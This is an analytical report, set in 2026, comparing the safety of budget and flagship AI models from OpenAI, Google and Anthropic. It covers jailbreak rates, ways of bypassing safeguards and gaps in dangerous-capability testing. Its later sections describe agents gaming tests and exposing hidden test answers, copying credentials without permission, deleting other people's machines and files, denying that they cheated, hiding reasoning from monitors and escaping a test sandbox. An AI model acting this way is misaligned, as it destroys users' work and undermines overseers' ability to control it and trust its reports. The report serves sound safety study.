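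Luna's protection was also reasonable by the standards of a few months earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which was better at hacking than Luna, with an earlier version of the same topic classifier and no activation classifiers. Terra complicates this argument because it was about as capable as GPT-5.5 and did get the activation classifiers. OpenAI had therefore raised its standard for models of that ability, but it did not apply the new protection to Luna.

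The argument is weaker for biology. thezvi read the July results as showing that Luna was substantially weaker than Sol and Terra. But in August OpenAI found that both Luna and Sol passed the threshold on three of the four tests it uses for a High rating. Those thresholds are based on the performance of human experts. A model at that level might already give a novice most of the dangerous help they could use. If so, Sol's extra ability would add little, and the two models would need similar filters.

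A model that is less dangerous per conversation can still pose as much risk overall if many more people use it, and anyone with a free ChatGPT account can use Luna. OpenAI doesn't discuss the number of users when it explains how it matched safeguards to models. It could settle much of the question by publishing how often Luna's own filter catches dangerous biology content.

### Retrying a blocked prompt on a weaker model

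OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they sometimes stop harmless work. When that happens, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can retry the prompt on a less capable model. This lets someone debugging their own network software, for example, continue without applying for special access.

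Anthropic similarly passes Fable 5's flagged requests to a weaker model. Both arrangements rest on the idea that a request too risky for the best model may be acceptable for a weaker one. That is reasonable for a hacking task that the weaker model probably can't complete, but less reassuring when the danger is a short piece of information that both models could provide.

The option could also let an attacker whose request was stopped by Sol's activation classifier send the same words to a model without such a classifier. OpenAI doesn't say which models it offers for retries. If Luna is one of them, the attacker would still face its own refusals, the safety reasoner and account monitoring. Luna's refusal rates were as good as Sol's, and the published scores suggest it would be harder to exploit than GPT-5 mini was in the NBC test.

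### GPT-6 and the new robustness training

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship and the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. On September 22 it released new versions of Sol and Luna, but not of Terra. OpenAI trained Astra with new techniques for resisting jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

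OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the cheaper models received this robustness training, though an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6 Sol and Luna "use the same types of data and training" as Astra. The cheaper models' scores make it very likely that they received it. The table shows how often each model resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks, again without outer safeguards.

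| Jailbreak subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Part of the improvement over GPT-5.6 comes from how OpenAI designed the test. It had attacker models write prompts that would beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score low. To check that the new models hadn't just learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. OpenAI didn't include GPT-5.6 Luna in the test, so there is no direct measure of how much the budget tier improved.

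Within GPT-6, the flagship, Astra, is clearly harder to jailbreak than Luna. Severe biology attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against Luna and 1.8% against Astra. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance are far apart, at 68.3% to 77.2% for Luna and 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra. Luna, the smaller model, seems to have either benefited less from the same training or received less of it.

OpenAI's standard biology test barely shows this. On severe requests, Astra and Sol responded safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%. On dual-use requests, the figures were 97.0% for Astra, 98.0% for Sol and 96.2% for Luna. Judged by these scores alone, the three tiers would seem nearly equally safe, just as GPT-5 mini had seemed as safe as GPT-5 on biology.

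Luna's cyber result is an exception, as it resisted 87.5% of the jailbreaks, more than Sol and not far below Astra. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 3.6% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra, yet far more biology jailbreaks worked on Luna than on Astra.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, which don't include activation classifiers. Yet GPT-6 Luna performs almost as well as Sol on some biology tests. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, Luna scored 49.1% and Sol 50.6%, while a strong human expert would score about 31%. For biology, the budget model is the easiest of the three to jailbreak and has a weaker outer layer of safeguards to catch what gets through. OpenAI's principle of matching safeguards to ability doesn't explain this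 well, because safeguards should also depend on how easily someone can get at the ability.

The principle holds up better for hacking. On recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra developed working attacks up to 31.5% of the time, Sol up to 5.5%, and Luna never did. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had cleared the smaller models by pointing to their flagship, but it couldn't do that this time because Astra was rated Critical. Instead, it ran automated hacking tests on Sol and Luna. It found that Sol was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already cleared, and that Luna was weaker than Sol. In biology, it skipped the Critical tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests.

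Some of the other testing gaps remained. OpenAI extended deployment simulation to GPT-6 Sol but not to GPT-6 Luna. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards on Astra, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no such figure for GPT-6 Luna, although its safeguards needed testing more than Astra's did.

GPT-6 Luna caught up with GPT-6 Sol in health. Both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, while Astra scored 64.7. Most free users didn't benefit, because GPT-6 Luna wasn't available in ordinary chat.

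OpenAI has since updated its larger models again. MacRumors (2026) reported on November 23 that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching paying ChatGPT users. There is apparently no GPT-6.2 Luna, so GPT-6 Luna remains the newest budget model. GPT-5.6 Luna, listed in October as the free default, predates the robustness training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the fixed set of jailbreaks, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar refusal scores in July, resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks without filters.

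## Google's Gemini Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro

OpenAI's tables put Sol and Luna side by side on the same tests. Google publishes a model card for each of its main Gemini models, but the safety scores in it show only how far the model moved from the previous one in the same tier. A buyer can find out whether the new Flash behaves better than the last Flash, but not whether it behaves better than Pro. (In the Gemini 3 generation, Pro was the flagship, Flash the cheaper tier and Flash-Lite the cheapest.)

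### Scores that show only change

Google reports five automated tests in these cards. Three measure how often the model breaks Google's content policies, one for text prompts, one for answers in various languages, and one for prompts that contain images. The fourth rates the tone of the model's refusals, and the fifth measures "unjustified refusals", Google's term for over-refusal. Each result is a difference in percentage points from an earlier model. If the rate of policy violations fell from 12% to 9%, the card would show only −3.

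The Pro figures below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The Flash figures come from its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and its 2026 cards *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The Flash-Lite figures come from its 2026 cards *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Lower is better in every column except tone.

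| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
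| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |

Google says 3.8 Flash "regressed slightly" in languages other than English. The rise of 5.4 points is the largest increase in violations in the table, and it cancels almost all of 3.6 Flash's improvement. Google doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether the rise is slight. Going from 2% to 7.4% would nearly quadruple violations, while going from 30% to 35.4% would increase them by less than a fifth. Google also doesn't name the languages, so a company with customers in Brazil or Indonesia can't tell whether the change affects them.

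Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite broke the text policies much less often than its predecessor but refused more harmless requests. Google DeepMind attributes the additional refusals to the model being more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. The earlier 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite had reduced both text violations and unjustified refusals.

Google says in every card that its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". This is reassuring about the worst cases, but it also means the automated grader makes a fair number of mistakes, so a change of a point or less, such as any of 3.1 Pro's, probably means nothing.

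### Why the changes can't rank Flash and Pro

Take the text test for the first two Gemini 3 models. 3 Flash improved on 2.5 Flash by 3.1 points, and 3 Pro improved on 2.5 Pro by 10.4, so Pro improved far more. Both of the following sets of violation rates, which are invented, would produce exactly those changes:

| | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 6.9% | 20% | 9.6% |
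| Case B | 15% | 11.9% | 15% | 4.6% |

In case A Flash is the safer of the two new models, and in case B it breaks the policies more than twice as often as Pro. If F and P are the rates of the two older models, the new Flash's rate minus the new Pro's is

(F − 3.1) − (P − 10.4) = F − P + 7.3.

3 Flash is therefore safer only if 2.5 Flash was more than 7.3 points better than 2.5 Pro, and the cards don't include the rate for either 2.5 model. One absolute score for each tier would show which is safer.

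Adding up the text changes as far as 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro reduces the 7.3 to 2.7, but that sum isn't reliable because Google didn't use the same test throughout. Google writes in each card that it keeps improving the tests and that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

The changes imply minimum failure rates for three models. Because 3.5 Flash-Lite can't have failed less than 0% of the text test, the grader must have flagged 3.1 Flash-Lite on at least 8.14% of it. By the same reasoning, it flagged 2.5 Pro on at least 10.4% of an earlier version of that test and 3.8 Flash on at least 5.4% of the multilingual test. The true rates could be much higher.

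### The regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest fall in safety scores came in 2025, when 2.5 Flash broke Google's policies more often than 2.0 Flash, according to the company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the changes from 2.0 Flash in percentage points for both the April preview and the final version.

| Test | April preview | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.1 | +8.7 |
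| Multilingual violations | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The regression grew between the preview and the final version, and the text figure more than doubled. Google said it had focused on making the model follow instructions, so it was more willing to answer prompts that older models had wrongly refused. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that most of the real violations were sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly asked for, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

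The explanation is plausible, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow some that it shouldn't, and the instruction score did rise sharply. Google also had evaluators from outside the development team run separate tests, and they found safety similar to 2.0 Flash's. These tests are better evidence than ones the developers could have tuned the model to, because the prompts were hidden from them. But Google reports only that safety was "similar", so nobody outside can check how that result fits with the 8.7-point rise.

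The later cards don't show clearly whether Google reversed the fall. The five text changes from 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash add up to −7.6, which would undo most of it. The image changes add up to only −2.3, which would leave 3.8 Flash more than 10 points worse on images than 2.0 Flash. That seems unlikely, because five cards in a row, including one for Flash-Lite, show no change on images, and the simplest explanation is that the models now fail the image test too rarely for the score to improve. If so, Google must have changed the test or the grader at some point, and the changes can't meaningfully be added up.

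### Five references back to the method

Readers have to open six model cards to find out how Google tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google refers them from the 3.8 Flash card to the 3.7 card for its evaluation method and safety policies, then through 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to 3 Pro. The Flash-Lite chain is shorter, from 3.5 to 3.1 to 3 Pro.

The 3 Pro card, from November 2025, does have useful information. Google lists automated and human tests during development, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red teaming, and an ethics and safety review before release. The policies are meant to prevent six kinds of content:

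- child sexual abuse material
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Google also names jailbreaks as a main risk, improved since 2.5 Pro but still unsolved, along with possible worsening over long conversations.

Google can reasonably document much of the background and a single set of policies once for the whole family, because it built 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 Pro, and each later Flash on the one before. Results don't carry over as easily. For example, the reference gives 3 Flash the same jailbreak risk as 3 Pro, but Google doesn't report how often jailbreaks work on either model. GPT-6 Luna was much easier to jailbreak than Astra, even though their training was similar.

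Google also says the tests changed in the meantime but not how, so the reader can't tell how much of a ten-month-old description still applied in September 2026. There are small signs of copying in the 3.8 Flash card, where the table compares tone with 3.7 Flash but the footnote explaining the tone score compares it with 3 Flash. They can't both be right, though the error makes little difference because the change is only 0.2 points.

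### Which models Google tested for dangerous abilities

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for the gravest risks. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose severe risk without extra protections. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to leave a safety buffer. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The full tests cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation of people, AI research, and behaviour that could help a model escape human control.

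| Model | Basis for clearing it | Red teamers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | Full tests | 2.5 Pro |
| 3 Flash | 3 Pro's results | 2.5 Flash |
| 3.1 Pro | Full tests, with extra ones on hacking | 3 Pro |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro's results | 2.5 Flash |
| 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro's results, plus hacking tests | 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro's results | 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro |
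| 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro's results, plus hacking tests | 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro |
| 3.7 Flash | Full tests | 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash's results | 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro |

Human red teaming was similar across the tiers. Specialists from outside the development team attacked every model, and every model met Google's launch requirements for child safety. The comparisons with 3.1 Pro are the most direct evidence of whether a cheap model behaves as safely as the flagship, but they concerned problems outside Google's strict policies, and Google reports only that the testers found "no egregious concerns".

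At first, Google DeepMind tested mainly Pro for dangerous abilities. It cleared 3 Flash on the grounds that it was less capable than 3 Pro, much as OpenAI cleared GPT-5.6 Luna by pointing to Sol. That argument became harder to make in May 2026, when 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro in 10 of the 13 benchmark comparisons on its model card. Google still called 3.1 Pro its most generally capable model and argued more narrowly that 3.5 Flash brought no material increase in dangerous abilities.

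Google repeated the argument in July for 3.6 Flash, which scored 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Automating AI research is one of the areas Google tracks, so the higher score looks like a material increase in a relevant capability, though Google's own research tests may have shown otherwise.

Three weeks later Google gave 3.7 Flash the full tests, and the budget model surpassed the flagship in two respects. It reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which 3.1 Pro had not. Experts got modestly more help from 3.7 Flash than from searching the web, and some got accurate, usable information on every stage of both scenarios tested. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Nobody outside Google knows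 whether 3.6 Flash would also have reached the alert threshold, since Google had cleared it on the basis of 3.1 Pro's results. 3.7 Flash was also stronger than 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and about equal on stealth. It could tell when it was being tested but couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

3.7 Flash also reached the alert threshold for hacking, so Google could no longer rely on the safety buffer to clear its successor in either area. It needed direct evidence about 3.8 Flash. Google says its assessments found no material increase over 3.7 Flash, but it doesn't describe them. For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, it had at least mentioned extra hacking tests. The launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, credits the gains in coding and reasoning partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity.

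Flash Cyber, a version of 3.8 Flash for trusted defenders that shares its core, found 71% of the vulnerabilities in a test where 3.7 Flash found 58.9%, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026). Finding a flaw doesn't show that a model can exploit it, and the ordinary 3.8 Flash may be weaker than Flash Cyber, but the result was still a good reason to describe 3.8 Flash's hacking tests.

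### When Flash was Google's newest line

Flash also had an advantage over Pro in 2026 because Google kept updating it. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no new card for a Pro or other flagship model between 3.1 Pro on February 19 and Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. Four Flash models and two Flash-Lites came out in between. 3.8 Flash, released on September 2, was the third Flash in six weeks, and Android Authority wrote that new frontier models were "nowhere in sight".

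Google DeepMind strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to make the model harder to jailbreak, and updated them again for 3.7. Google released 3.8 Flash with safeguards in the same areas. Flash Cyber has looser safeguards on hacking, so Google restricts who can use it. Google also reports a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, as measured by Gray Swan, but gives no figure in the post, so the claim can't be compared with results for Claude Haiku or 3.1 Pro.

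A customer who chose Flash over Pro that September may well have gotten the better-protected model. Google could also have added the newer safeguards to 3.1 Pro, since they may sit outside the model, but 3.1 Pro's February model card predates them. GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5 had a similar advantage when they were their companies' newest models.

Flash had also become less of a budget model. Willison noted that 3.5 Flash cost three times as much as the preview of 3 Flash and six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite. In July 2026, 3.6 Flash was listed at $1.50 per million input tokens, only a quarter less than 3.1 Pro's $2. Google later cut that to $0.75 until the end of the year, a rate that 3.7 and 3.8 Flash share. Flash-Lite stayed cheap, with 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30, but the model cards show no full dangerous-capability tests for that tier. On one coding benchmark, though, 3.5 Flash-Lite and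 3.1 Pro both scored 54.2%.

### Gemini 4

Google named its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements instead of calling them Flash and Pro. Argon and Carbon are the most expensive, Neon is in the middle and Hydrogen is the cheapest.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and is by far the fullest safety document for any Google model discussed here. It covers the filters that run while the model answers, account enforcement, tests by outside organizations, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. It also examines whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests of dangerous abilities and whether it cheats or overreaches when acting as an agent. The Flash cards cover several of these subjects in a sentence or not at all.

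The documentation for the other three models is thinner or came later. Google DeepMind's index, whose newest entry dates from November 5, includes Argon but not Carbon, which Google had launched a week before that date. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called Carbon "our strongest model", so a flagship can also lack a prompt card. Hydrogen and Neon came out on November 12 and 18, after the newest entry in the index.

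Google released Neon with less caution than the costlier Argon and Carbon. Those two went first to organizations that defend against cyberattacks, while Neon went straight to paying users, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. With security filters off, Neon scored 48.3% on a test of exploiting software flaws and Carbon scored 54.8%, which somewhat supports the lighter treatment. But their general ability is about the same. At their highest settings, Neon scored 61 and Carbon 60 on an independent index of intelligence. Google therefore couldn't clear Neon simply by calling it less capable than Carbon, as it had cleared 3 Flash by calling it less capable than 3 Pro.

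Neon now costs 25% less per token than Argon, but it cost 50% more for its first 12 days. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as offering frontier-level intelligence "at a lower cost". TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists its price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. When Neon launched, Argon was on an introductory rate of $2 and $10. On December 1, Argon and Carbon prices both doubled to $4 and $20, while Neon and Hydrogen prices stayed the same, according to *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

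## Cheating and overreach by cheap and costly agents

Readers can't use Google's model cards to rank its cheap models against its expensive ones, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, puts several of them on one scale. It covers 17 safety benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. On that benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Flash is the cheaper model, but most of the gap probably comes from Neon being a generation newer.

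### How Gray Swan counts cheating

The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files they expect to reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

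A model's score is its cheating rate averaged over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, which is about what Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored. With so few scenarios, the scores are imprecise, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

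### Tier and generation

The table pairs models from the same provider.

| Provider | First model | Second model | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Tier |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | Tier |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6% | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | Tier |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Generation |
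| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6% | Mostly generation |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | Both |

The top models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not cheat measurably less than the cheaper Sol and Opus. But Sol and Opus are not budget models, and Faisal gives no score for Luna or Haiku, so only the Google results in the table provide evidence about budget models.

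Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, cheated more than twice as often as Neon, which came out six days later. With only 25 scenarios, even a gap of 10.6 points might be chance. Price also doesn't predict how the Gemini 4 models rank. Faisal reports that they scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so Argon or Carbon must have scored 19.5%, and both cost more than Hydrogen.

The 54.8-point gap between 3.8 Flash and Neon splits into 44.2 points from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen and 10.6 from Hydrogen to Neon. That would put about four fifths of the gap in the ten weeks between the releases of 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen, but the estimate is rough because Hydrogen costs twice as much as 3.8 Flash at its discounted price and may be a bigger model. Anthropic's Opus line is a better check because the tier stayed the same, and the newer Opus model's rate was 10 points lower.

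The tracker's jailbreak tests show small gaps too. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons worked 2.3% of the time on GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% on Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% and 2.9%. GPT-6.1 Terra, which isn't a flagship either, was the hardest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public jailbreak competition in November. A low cheating score doesn't imply resistance to prompt injection, and Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it.

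### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

A few months earlier, the model with the worst reputation for cheating was a flagship. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

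METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR considered none of these figures robust.

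METR's findings are strong evidence that a flagship can cheat a lot, but weak evidence that flagships cheat more than budget models. METR didn't report results for Terra or Luna, and it gave no percentage for Sol. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples on hacking tasks and 15% of GPT-5.5's. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. Sol was not unusual in cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

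OpenAI thinks the cheating METR saw may come from better instruction following and training intended to make Sol more persistent. When OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work, it also found that Sol took actions a reasonable user would "likely not anticipate and strongly object to" more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low.

In one incident from OpenAI's internal use, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. In another incident, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it picked three others and ran the cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that someone's uncommitted work might have been lost.

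OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt stresses persistence. If so, the way OpenAI sells its models adds to the flagship's risk. At the June preview, only Sol offered the maximum reasoning level and a mode that delegates work to several agents, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

In a related test, OpenAI checked whether Sol and the cheaper Terra could follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might be able to hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads its reasoning. With reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability was low, similar to that of earlier models.

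METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. The low scores on Gray Swan's tracker therefore call for some caution, because the scores alone can't show whether a model hid a shortcut. This applies especially to flagships, which are probably better at hiding one.

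### Overwriting the user's work

OpenAI tested all three GPT-5.6 models for accidental data loss. It gave each model challenging tasks in a workspace where it had planted changes belonging to the user, and checked whether the model finished the task without overwriting them. OpenAI published two scores, one for leaving the changes alone and one for both leaving them alone and getting the task right. The table shows three outcomes derived from these scores.

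| Model | Task right, user's work intact | Task wrong, user's work intact | User's work overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

For every ten tasks Luna completed properly, it overwrote the user's work in about eight others. For Sol, the figure was about four. A customer who sends difficult coding jobs to Luna to save money therefore gets fewer finished jobs and more lost work. These cases are deliberately awkward, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use.

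OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it used. If each model did at least 130, chance could not easily explain the 10-point gap in overwriting between Sol and Luna. For the 2-point gap between Sol and Terra, each model would have to do nearly 3,000 tasks.

The newer flagship did worse than the older one at avoiding overwriting. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to prevent the problem, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without them. thezvi approved of building the protection into the model but called the decline "a scary place to see performance going backwards". A new generation can evidently make an agent less careful as well as more honest.

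Luna was as good as Sol at following a simpler safety rule, which was to ask the user to confirm an action while operating a computer. Luna scored 100% on financial transactions, compared with 98% for Sol and Terra, and all three scored 93% or 94% on general confirmations.

### Losing track of limits and working around them

An agent can cause harm through incompetence, when it loses track of what it shouldn't touch, or through persistence, when it recognizes a limit and works around it. Luna's results look more like incompetence. It asked permission as reliably as Sol when the rule was clear, but it did worse when it had to remember which edits belonged to the user while solving a hard problem. Sol's use of the saved credentials is a clear case of persistence, because finding and copying them took skill and several deliberate steps.

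Many failures are harder to classify. The agent that deleted the file from the build cache may not have checked whether anyone needed it, or may have known that someone did and deleted it anyway. Gray Swan counts both as cheating, so we can't tell from 3.8 Flash's 62.8% which problem it had. Some of Sol's overwriting may have been deliberate too. OpenAI studied the model's reasoning in a version of the data-loss test and found that it described planned deletions and changes to existing files more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did. OpenAI cautions that this makes the behaviour easier to detect and doesn't necessarily mean it happens more often.

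One way to separate the two causes is to state the limit explicitly and see whether the agent still crosses it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did this with 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, using three versions of the prompt. Stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Four models cheated more in response to a ban, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

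An instruction not to cheat doesn't necessarily restrain cheaper models more easily. On Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, it had much less effect on Haiku 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, though Haiku had cheated less to begin with.

Training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scores the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model, never took them, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1-Zero, cheated much less. The main difference is that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result. If that kind of training causes persistence, a budget model that gets enough of it could become just as persistent.

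Current evidence suggests that the bigger danger is incompetence in budget models and persistence in flagships, particularly on long jobs at high reasoning effort. The claim about budget models is better supported because OpenAI ran the data-loss test on all three sibling models. The claim about flagships rests mainly on comparisons between Sol and GPT-5.5, which are both flagships, and partly on the inference that a model has to be capable to get around a serious obstacle.

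User reports suggest that overreach is a more common complaint than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, with some reports in more than one category. The reports are unverified and not broken down by model tier, and people may be less likely to notice a shortcut than a deleted folder.

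A persistent agent can do damage far beyond the user's files. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer, but doesn't name the models. Backups would limit the harm from an agent that carelessly overwrites files, but would do little against one that looks for other people's credentials. A company using a flagship agent therefore also needs to restrict what the agent can access.

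## Experiments on models of different sizes

Comparisons between commercial siblings can't isolate the effect of size, because companies rarely publish how big their models are or how much safety training each one received. Open-weight families come closer. Meta, Alibaba, Google and others release several sizes of a model for anyone to download. Within a family the maker, the data and the training recipe stay roughly the same while the size changes. Researchers can run these models without a provider's filters, choose the settings themselves, and train the models further to see what happens. (The number in a name such as Qwen2.5-7B is the parameter count in billions.)

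### Jailbreaks in the Llama and Qwen families

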